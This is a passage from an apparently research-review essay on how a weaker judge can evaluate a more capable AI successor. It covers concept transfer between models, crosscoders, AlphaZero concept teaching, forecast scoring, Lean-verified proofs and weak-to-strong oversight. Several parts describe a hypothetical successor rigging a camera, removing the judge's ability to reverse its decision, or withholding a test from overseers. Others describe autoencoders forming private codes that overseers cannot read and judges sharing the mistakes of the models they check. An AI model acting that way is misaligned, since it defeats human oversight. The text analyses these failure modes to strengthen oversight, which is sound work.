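For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to produce this improvement. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems transferred 2 percent of the refusal effect, and random directions produced at most 1 percent. Armstrong and colleagues say an earlier study by Syed failed this random-direction check because random directions there changed behaviour about as much as the transferred one.

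Their explanation is *coverage*. A linear map can carry only those parts of a direction along which its training examples vary. Suppose a concept's direction is (3, 4), but the second number is the same in every example used to fit the map. The map then carries only (3, 0). The coverage score is the length of this part divided by the length of the whole direction, which is 3/5, or 0.6. In real networks, each part of the direction can be partly covered. Across more than 16,000 runs, transfer rose with this score, which a judge can calculate without any labels from the target.

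Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, carried individual words across. For each word $t$ they calculated the vector that, added at a given layer, most raises the model's tendency to produce that word:

$$v_t=J^{\top}u_t.$$

Here $J$ describes how small changes at that layer affect the last layer on average, and $u_t$ holds the weights that turn the last layer into a score for the word. One rotation between two language models was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others. A rotated vector for "dog" should also raise the score for "puppy" more than the score for "carburetor" in the receiving model. These side effects correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map.

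They also transferred word vectors from language models to a model that describes pictures. They took a photograph of two dogs side by side and added the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to the left half. The model then described an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. In tests with various pairs of objects, the model's description placed the new object only in the steered half 92 percent of the time.

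Transfer was much weaker with image classifiers that had never learned from text. Vectors from language models had 23 percent of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and vectors transferred in the other direction had 20 percent. About two thirds of the effect was shared with closely related classes, so most of what transferred was the broad category rather than the particular animal or object. Murphy and Brostow found no such match for vision networks that had learned without labels.

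### Larger differences in ability

A judge needs these methods to work on a successor more capable than the judge, and a few experiments come close to testing this. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, where it had 101 percent of the effect of the larger model's own direction. The reverse transfer reached 96 percent. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings between GTE and Qwen, which is 37 times larger than GTE. In both directions, the translated embedding matched the right text first about 90 percent of the time, though among only 1,024 candidates. The translator took 20 days to train.

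A difference in size alone therefore does not prevent translation, at least for concepts that the smaller network already has. But models from different developers are trained on much the same human writing, and a billion-parameter model can already recognise a harmful request or a favourable review. The correctness directions are a somewhat harder test, because the larger models can answer more questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, however, the models' own directions all gave accuracies between 66 and 85 percent, so this test could reveal little of the stronger models' extra knowledge.

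None of these experiments included a case in which the more capable network could detect that the other had been misled, and in such a case the best remedy for poor transfer can make things worse. Suppose the successor represents a vault by two numbers, one for whether the camera shows a diamond and one for whether the diamond is there. The judge has a single number for "the diamond is there", which it sets from the camera image. In ordinary cases, the successor's state is (1, 1) when the judge outputs yes and (0, 0) when it outputs no. A map fitted on those cases turns the judge's concept into the direction (1, 1). A theft with a faked picture has the state (1, 0) and scores 1 along that direction, halfway between an empty pedestal at 0 and a real diamond at 2.

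Now suppose the judge adds unlabelled cases from the vault to improve coverage, and half of the added cases where the camera shows a diamond are secretly thefts. The judge's "yes" now corresponds on average to (1, 0.5), and so does the carried direction. A theft still scores 1, but a real diamond scores only 1.5, so the theft's score is closer to a real diamond's than to an empty pedestal's. With more thefts among the added cases, the direction approaches (1, 0), which depends only on what the camera shows. Harmful requests helped Armstrong and colleagues' maps because the smaller models could generally recognise them too.

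## Concepts the judge does not have

Even a perfect map between two networks can translate a concept only if both have it in some form. The *remainder* of a translation is whatever the successor uses that no map to the judge's concepts captures. For example, a successor might divide Rain into Rain-1 and Rain-2, a distinction the judge lacks. This distinction belongs to the remainder only if something depends on it. If floods often followed Rain-2 and never Rain-1, the distinction would help predict floods that look like chance to the judge.

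How much of the world-model the judge lacks concepts for depends on which maps the judge allows between the model's concepts and its own. If the judge allows any map, almost nothing is missing, but if it allows only linear ones, even a simple nonlinear combination of its own concepts may count as missing.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a distinction a *xeno-representation* if a language model uses it and no adequate human concept matches it. The paper separates finding such a distinction from interpreting it. Researchers might locate it, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it represents.

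Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to support the idea that a network can have properties people cannot describe. People can write only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but a network whose activations vary continuously has more possible properties than that, so most of them have no description. Real networks, however, store activations with limited precision, so a long enough list could define any property of their states. The argument also doesn't show whether trained networks use any of the indescribable properties, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

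### Definitions, examples and failure

The judge could define some missing concepts, but only at great length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare this to having to describe a house whenever one wants to mention it. Other concepts have no usable definition, but the judge could learn them from examples, as the physics students Kuhn describes learned "force" and "mass". There may also be concepts the judge could not learn at all, perhaps because applying them means weighing ten thousand measurements at once.

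Every concept the successor has is definable in principle, because the successor's weights define it in arithmetic that the judge understands. Definability in principle is therefore too easy a standard, since nobody can use such a definition. The judge needs to know whether a definition or a set of examples would help in practice.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) measures a person's grasp of a machine concept by how well they predict how it applies to new examples. A judge could take this test before getting any help, after reading the best available definition, and again after studying labelled examples. If accuracy stays at chance after the definition but reaches 90 percent after the examples, the concept can be learned even though it can't be usefully defined.

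If the judge's accuracy never improves, the concept may be unlearnable, but the examples may also have been badly chosen or the judge may have had too little time. Repeated failures cannot prove that a better teacher would also fail. High accuracy can also mislead, because the judge may have learned something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, as a picture of a diamond usually accompanies a diamond.

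### Noticing that something is missing

The judge may not know that it lacks a concept. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting a missing concept by looking for known concepts that relate to each other in a contradictory way. Its example is a navigator who believes the earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a diver who descends 10 kilometres at the equator gets about 16 kilometres nearer to both, measured along a sphere at the diver's depth. The navigator cannot explain this because he has no concept of depth.

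The test compares two known concepts, 1 and 2, with an unnamed direction, 3, found in a network's activations. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between two of them, positive when they rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls, the three are *frustrated* when

$$s_{12}\,s_{13}\,s_{23}<0.$$

On the surface the two distances oppose each other, even though both fall as depth increases. All three similarities are negative, so their product is also negative.

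Parisini and colleagues simulated a round world and a flat one 50 times each. Their frustration score was higher in the round world when they weighted each direction by its effect on the network's predictions, but ordinary angles between the vectors did not distinguish the two worlds. In the flat world, depth still affected whether a hidden treasure was within reach, but the test could not detect this because depth was independent of both distances and so produced no contradiction.

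### Dictionaries shared by two networks

A *crosscoder*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for differences without starting from known concepts. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two networks that process the same text. For each input $x$, it finds one list of feature strengths, $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses that list to reconstruct both networks' activation vectors:

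$$\tilde h^A(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \tilde h^B(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B+b^B.$$

Feature $j$ contributes the vector $d_j^A$ to network A and $d_j^B$ to network B, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. If both vectors are long, the networks share the feature. If $d_j^B$ has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to belong to A alone.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. To keep the lists of active features short, the original method adds a penalty proportional to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and contributes 3 units to a chat model's activations and 0.9 to those of the base model from which the chat model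 was trained. If training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus twice the total vector length, the chat model's vector gets a length of 2 and the base model's a length of 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although it contributes 30 percent as much to the base model.

The crosscoder may also represent a shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty for the pair is the same as for one shared feature, so the penalty does not favour the accurate representation.

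To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of its chat vector that best reconstructs the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, most of the 3,176 features that the original method marked as chat-only failed this check.

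The researchers had more success with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and does not directly penalize vector length. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine. One responded to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. When they added the half of the features that looked most chat-specific to the base model's activations and let the chat model finish the calculation, the gap between the two models' predictions early in a reply fell by 50 percent. Adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent.

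But the features did not capture everything that differed. Over whole replies, the crosscoder's full description of the chat model closed 59 percent of the gap, while the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to describe closed slightly more on its own. A judge who reads a clean list of exclusive features may therefore miss much of what differs.

### Comparing models of different families

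BatchTopK has since become common in such comparisons, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026). But Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out a bias in the opposite direction. A crosscoder improves its total score most by finding features that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to learn features exclusive to one model late or not at all. They therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms.

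They then compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with a DeepSeek model. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, they translated it to the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. A feature exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square without steering, but gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the feature. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected.

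These results are useful for auditing, but they reveal little about concepts that people lack. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may understand the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them. They also selected features partly by reading automatic explanations, so a feature that nobody could explain was unlikely to appear in the findings. Most of the exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the named ones did not appear in every training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that the field has underexplored concepts that matter to a model but match no human category.

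An unmatched feature may also represent familiar concepts in an unfamiliar arrangement. Suppose the judge has separate features for colour and shape, while the successor has one feature for each combination, such as "red square". A map can translate between their activation vectors without loss, even though none of their individual features match. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) call success at mapping between activations *translation* and success at matching individual features *concept consistency*. They found that training for either does not reliably produce the other.

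They also found that a crosscoder's encoder for one network generally cannot translate on its own, because the crosscoder adds up evidence from both networks before deciding which features are active. A judge who wants to read the successor alone needs a different method. Their method trains an autoencoder for each network and penalises disagreement between them, and it needs matched inputs for as little as 1 percent of the data. In one test, annotators saw pictures that strongly activated a feature in one network and chose between two sets of pictures from another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features from networks trained without any alignment.

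### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that probes found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

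They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to expect about 61 percent of the points against the weaker. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector $v$ that scored the preferred line higher at every step:

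$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every step }t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and of a worse one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, tends to give a vector with few non-zero entries, though the zero vector is a useless solution. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Other positions in which the same vector satisfies the inequality are then used as examples of the concept.

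The researchers tested whether a concept was teachable by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves in the concept's positions. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through the examples, it played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

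The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets of positions through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they used, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first filter and about 175 would survive both.

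Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to solve puzzles built from three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts, and then attempted new puzzles built from the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
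| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles to solving 47 percent. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because of that pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

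The grandmasters could apply such ideas without a definition, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. But the study compared each player only with their own earlier score, so the players may have improved simply because seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first 12 or 16 puzzles encouraged them to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this less likely for players who routinely look for such moves anyway, but a control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have tested it better.

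The filters also leave out the concepts that would worry a judge most. The search considered only linear concepts, one for each plan, and the tests kept only those that another network could learn. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 percent to the choice of student, so we cannot tell from the figure how many concepts weaker versions already had and how many were too hard to teach. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, so a concept it learned easily might still be too hard for any person to learn. The study therefore shows that some concepts absent from human play are probably learnable, but not what share.

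### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from puzzles because they already share a board and a way of recording moves. For domains without that common ground, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. To capture a Gemma model's own standard for a good answer, they had it score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for the latter, it could refuse even to give a recipe for tiramisu, from which the researchers inferred that Gemma rates its own refusals poorly.

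Using a new word for a model's concept also makes people less tempted to assume that the concept matches a human one. Someone who labels a feature "sentiment" may stop looking for how it differs from sentiment. But a label does not explain anything by itself, so researchers still need a way to find out what the new word means.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma a questionnaire about the new word, and a stronger model wrote a description from its replies. They then replaced the word with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows what share of the difference between ordinary answers and the training examples each version reproduced.

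| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This check shows how a description affects the model, which may differ from what the description means to a person. When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and also made the replies of Google's larger Gemini model much shorter. "Lack" works as a synonym for brevity for both models, but it would mislead a person who read it in a description.

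The seven concepts were also ones that people had chosen and could already name. A harder one was "more probable according to a stronger model", which has no obvious description in terms of style or content. Gemma produced such answers 28 percent of the time after seeing five examples and 67 percent of the time when it used a new word. The word let people control the concept but didn't reveal what such answers have in common. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports a related limit. A learned word for the Eiffel Tower activated information already in the model, but one for an invented tower in Montevideo conveyed only the general theme and left the model uncertain whether the tower was in Montevideo or Buenos Aires.

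In a *natural language autoencoder*, one network describes an activation vector in existing English words and another rebuilds the vector from the description. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises the method, and an earlier result by Chalnev, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports the criticism. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, which Chalnev took as evidence that the round trip from vector to words and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. In artificial tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two networks regularly developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Such a description could carry a concept the judge lacks without the judge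 noticing.

So a judge who wants to know what a word means also has to run the prediction test, which checks whether people who have read the description can tell which new inputs the word applies to.

### Whether to refuse what one cannot learn

If the judge has tried definitions, examples and new words and still cannot predict when one of the successor's concepts applies, one could argue that the judge should refuse the successor. Monitors look for things people can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Pierucci and colleagues warn that these categories may cover only part of what drives a model's behaviour. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that a system that reasons in alien terms could more easily mislead its overseers, even when it appears to explain itself.

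The obvious objection to accepting only familiar concepts is that this rule would have rejected good science. Followers of Descartes found attraction at a distance unintelligible, and a judge who followed the rule would have gone on believing that the planets circle the earth.

But students were learning Newton's concepts within a few generations. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) holds that a machine's discovery can change human culture only if people can recognise it as better, learn it and pass it on, and Newton's theory met all three conditions. The historical examples therefore count only against refusing concepts that one could eventually learn. Unfortunately, the judge cannot tell at the time whether a concept is unlearnable or just not learned yet, since repeated failure is the only evidence for either, so a strict rule would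 have rejected Newton's theory in practice, even if not in principle.

A successor that acts may rig the camera or remove the judge's chance to reverse the decision, which is a better reason to treat it differently from a theory. An astronomer who adopted Copernicus's system could test it against the sky and go back to Ptolemy if it failed, because a theory does not control which observations astronomers see.

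Refusing every successor with an unlearnable concept would also go too far. It would probably exclude systems already in use, since nobody can explain why "lack" should mean "brief" to two language models. The decision should depend on whether the concept affects something the judge has to protect. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that theoretical concepts will become alien sooner than everyday ones, because physicists have replaced their basic concepts many times since ancient Greece, while people's concept of a dog has hardly changed. If that is right, the judge may understand what a plan is supposed to do to the diamond but not the physics the plan relies on.

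A concept the judge cannot learn is a good reason to refuse a plan if the plan's effect on the diamond depends on that concept and the judge has no other way to check the result. It is a weak reason to reject the successor's forecasts, because the judge can compare them with what happens. A chess player can follow AlphaZero's advice without understanding it because the player can recognize checkmate, whereas the owners of the vault can check on the diamond only through the camera.

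## Judging a successor without translating it

A judge can check a successor's forecasts without understanding the concepts behind them. It needs only the forecasts, the outcomes and a rule for scoring one against the other.

### Scoring forecasts

The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the judge and the successor both forecast whether some event will occur on each of 100 trials, and it occurs on 80 of them. The successor gives it a probability of 0.8 every time and the judge 0.6. The successor's lead is

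$$80\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.6}+20\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 33.2-20=13.2\text{ bits}.$$

Each bit doubles the odds, so these outcomes were about 9,400 times as probable under the successor's forecasts as under the judge's. A judge who started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of its own figure should now favour the successor's by about 9 to 1. The calculation doesn't refer to anyone's latent variables, so it works even if the successor explains the event by causes the judge has never heard of, or has no explanation at all.

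Forecasters cannot expect to gain under this rule by overstating or understating their confidence. If an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 loses 0.72 bits per trial on average compared with perfect foresight, while a forecast of 0.6 loses 0.85 bits and one of 0.95 loses 0.92.

The judge learns most from trials on which its forecasts and the successor's differ strongly. In the example, the successor gained about 0.13 bits per trial. If it had assigned 0.99 where the judge assigned 0.5, and 0.99 was the correct probability, it would have gained an average of 0.92 bits per trial, and 15 trials would have provided more evidence than the original hundred. A judge short of time should therefore ask for the successor's most surprising forecasts. A small lead is weak evidence. If the event had occurred on only 70 of the 100 trials, the judge would have finished about 0.9 bits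 ahead.

### Brownian motion as a crucial experiment

To score forecasts, both sides must record the same outcome for each trial, which seems to require a shared description of that outcome. Such a description may not exist if, as Feyerabend held, predictions from incommensurable theories cannot contradict each other. He nevertheless argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* that an experiment can decide between two such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jitter of microscopic particles suspended in a liquid.

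According to the second law of classical thermodynamics, nothing can keep itself moving just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle does this, but to prove it directly, experimenters would have had to measure the particle's exact path and the work it did against the liquid's resistance, then show that the liquid had lost the same amount of heat. No instrument was precise enough, so defenders of the classical theory could keep denying that the particle broke the law.

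In the rival theory, the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and the second law holds only on average. In 1905, Einstein used it to calculate how far the molecules' impacts should move a particle:

$$\overline{x^2}=\frac{RT}{3\pi\eta a N_A}\,t.$$

Here $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared displacement along one axis after time $t$, $T$ is the temperature, $\eta$ is the liquid's viscosity and $a$ is the particle's radius. $R$ is the gas constant and $N_A$ is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. For a particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide in water, Einstein expected a typical displacement of about 0.0008 millimetres in a second and 0.006 millimetres in a minute. An experimenter can test these predictions with a microscope and a clock, without measuring how much heat the particle takes from the liquid.

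Sirtes and Oberheim describe in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* how Einstein said in advance what each result would mean. If the motion occurred as predicted, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true of objects visible under a microscope. If it did not, that would count heavily against the kinetic theory. The physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions between 1908 and 1911. Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent opponent of atoms, later accepted that the classical theory had only limited validity.

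One side would have described Perrin's observations as the path of a body struck by molecules, and the other as the path of a body in a continuous fluid. Feyerabend thought this difference was unimportant, because what causes an observer to make a report is separate from what the report means. Trained observers can mark the same dot on the same grid whatever they believe about matter.

He defined predictive success in the same spirit. His definition uses a robot that has no senses but has a theory and a description of the starting conditions built in. The theory predicts well if the robot reacts to its surroundings exactly as trained observers who don't know the theory do. The test compares behaviour, so it requires no translation. The old theory can lose because the new one has correctly predicted something it cannot explain, even if neither side contradicts the old theory's predictions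 in that theory's own terms.

Feyerabend admitted that this criterion is somewhat arbitrary, since the observers' reactions depend partly on the theories they hold. It also relies on a shared practice instead of a shared language, and the judge has to fix that practice before the test and keep it out of the successor's control. A practice for marking dots can establish only where the dots go, so two observers who fully agree about what appears on a camera screen may still disagree about what is in the room.

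Feyerabend also drew a stronger conclusion, that without a rival theory nobody could have shown that Brownian motion refuted the second law. The philosopher Ronald Laymon attacked this claim, and *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) defends it. A judge needs only the weaker point that experimenters can learn from a rival theory what to measure. Sirtes and Oberheim stress that the motion was familiar long before 1905 and that Einstein's contribution was a quantitative prediction. A successor might similarly predict something that the judge could always have observed but never thought to measure.

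### Values that guide the choice

Kuhn denied that any rule could settle the choice between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standards he discussed as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). Because these are values, not rules, two scientists can accept all five but weigh them differently and so choose different theories. Einstein had earlier described judging how natural a theory's premises are as a "reciprocal weighing of incommensurable qualities".

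Copernicus's system at first predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Ptolemy's. It became clearly more accurate only after Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses. A judge who went by forecasts alone would have had little reason to adopt it in 1543. Astronomers who did adopt it often cited its simple explanation of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards.

Even an exact score requires such judgements, because someone has to choose the trials. Suppose a successor gains 0.13 bits on each forecast for an ordinary day and loses 0.9 bits on each one for a storm. It scores higher overall if the test contains more than about seven ordinary days for every storm. How many storms to include depends on what the judge wants the forecasts for, so a sailor and a farmer could reasonably choose differently.

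But this leaves less room for disagreement than Kuhn's list suggests. A harbour master who wants only storm warnings can score those and ignore the successor's other predictions. Simplicity is a poor guide when the judge does not know the successor's vocabulary, since how simple a theory looks depends on the language it is stated in. Fruitfulness is also hard to assess until people have used the successor for a while. Of Kuhn's values, accuracy and scope are the easiest to assess from outside.

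### Products that can be checked

Sometimes the judge can check the successor's output directly. If the successor says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the judge can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the successor found the factors. Similarly, a computer can check that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones if the successor writes the proof in a formal language.

The largest example so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. One version of it is that the number of primes up to $n$ differs by at most roughly $\sqrt n$ from the number one would expect if each whole number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime. For example, one would expect 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129, which is less than the square root of a million, 1,000.

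On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's AI models had found. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The same day, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

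Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the proof only once they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. Until then, they can still use the theorem in other proofs.

They can do so because they understand the statement. Specialists had written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and checked it carefully. The communities put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. They had two independent programs confirm that Alpöge's proof established exactly this statement, so nobody had to translate the other 17 million lines.

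A small mistake in a theorem's formal statement can make a valid proof useless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. The real theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ all to zero refutes it. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but other misstatements are true and can be proved. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

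The statement itself can also depend on concepts that no person has checked. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to a post on Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. The author considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a mistaken definition would often make the theorem false, but a proof cannot reveal a mistake that leaves the theorem true and changes what it is about.

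A formal proof also does not show that its accompanying explanation is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow with the argument written for human readers, and found that the two did not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem. A judge can therefore accept a successor's product while doubting the successor's explanation of it.

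Few things a judge cares about can be stated so precisely in shared terms. For example, one could prove that a vault's control program never sends the signal to open the door unless two keys are used. But the proof would cover only the program's variables, and someone would still have to show that the door stays shut when no signal arrives.

### Weaker judges of stronger models

When no outcome or proof settles the matter, the judge has to rely on its own assessment of the successor's work. Researchers study this by using a weaker AI model as the judge. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, two generations older. GPT-4 outperformed the model that supplied the answers. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, the generation between them.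 The results were much worse for predicting which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer.

The strong model succeeded because it already had the relevant concepts and needed only a hint about which to use. A judge can't count on this when its own mistakes follow a pattern, because the successor may learn the pattern too.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four kinds of game. They used a gap of 400 rating points, at which the stronger player in chess would expect to win about 91 percent of the available points. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debates and only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which was spotting a hidden flaw in code. These estimates are extrapolated from models that are now old, but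 they suggest that success depends heavily on whether the task helps the weaker side.

Another problem with using an AI model as the judge is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a successor gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the judge gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, they share about two mistakes, so the judge flags about eight of the successor's ten wrong answers. If they share eight mistakes, the judge flags only two. The two models would also agree on 86 questions instead of 74, which would make the judge seem more reliable even though it catches fewer errors.

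Two studies from 2025 found such overlap in real models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The same study found that a strong model gained more from a weak teacher when the two had different knowledge.

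A judge should choose assistants that fail in different ways from the successor, even if some of them are less accurate. The Lean community did something similar for the Riemann hypothesis by using several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

### What good results leave open

A forecast score contains no information about an agent's aims, since agents with different aims can make the same forecasts. If an agent can influence the outcome, its score may not even measure how well it understands the world. For example, an agent that controls a camera can predict with certainty what the screen will show and then make the prediction come true. The judge can avoid this by scoring only events that the successor cannot affect, but this leaves out the consequences of the successor's plans, which the judge most needs to know about.

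A successor's behaviour in tests reveals more about its aims than its forecasts do, but only for situations like those in the tests. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the judge can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases, provided that future cases come from the same mix as the tests. Agents with different aims may also behave identically in every test, for the same reason that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest reporter.

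A lead in forecasting is no better protection against new conditions. Suppose something unprecedented happens after the 100 trials in the first example, and the judge had given it a probability of 0.5 and the successor 0.001. The successor loses about 9 bits to the judge on this trial but is still about 4 bits ahead in total, even though it had given the most important event almost no chance of occurring. A judge who expects a few unusual cases to matter most should score them separately and look at the worst of them as well as the total.

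Some facts make no difference to any observable. If a thief replaced a diamond with a fake that gave every instrument the same reading, "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" would give each reading the same probability. Each reading would contribute $\log_2 1=0$ bits, so taking more readings would not help. To tell the two claims apart, the judge would need a new observable, such as a test of the stone's hardness. The successor may know which test would work, as the kinetic theorists did with Brownian motion, but a successor that had helped the thief would have no reason to suggest it.

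### Having a property and being recognised as having it

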